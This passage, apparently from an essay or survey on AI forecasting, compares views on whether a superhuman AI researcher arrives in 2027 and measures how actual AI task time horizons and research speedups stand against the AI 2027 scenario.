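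Others accept part of the update. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence is about automating AI research and doesn't show that an AI researcher could quickly become superhuman at everything else, which might require data from outside AI research.

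Whether AI is ahead of or behind the scenario also depends on the measure. Naam calculates that the time horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times as long as those OpenAI observes in its own work at 80% reliability, and 114 times as long as Google's. So by late 2026, AI was far behind the scenario in the length of real tasks it could complete, but ahead in how much it sped up research at one company.
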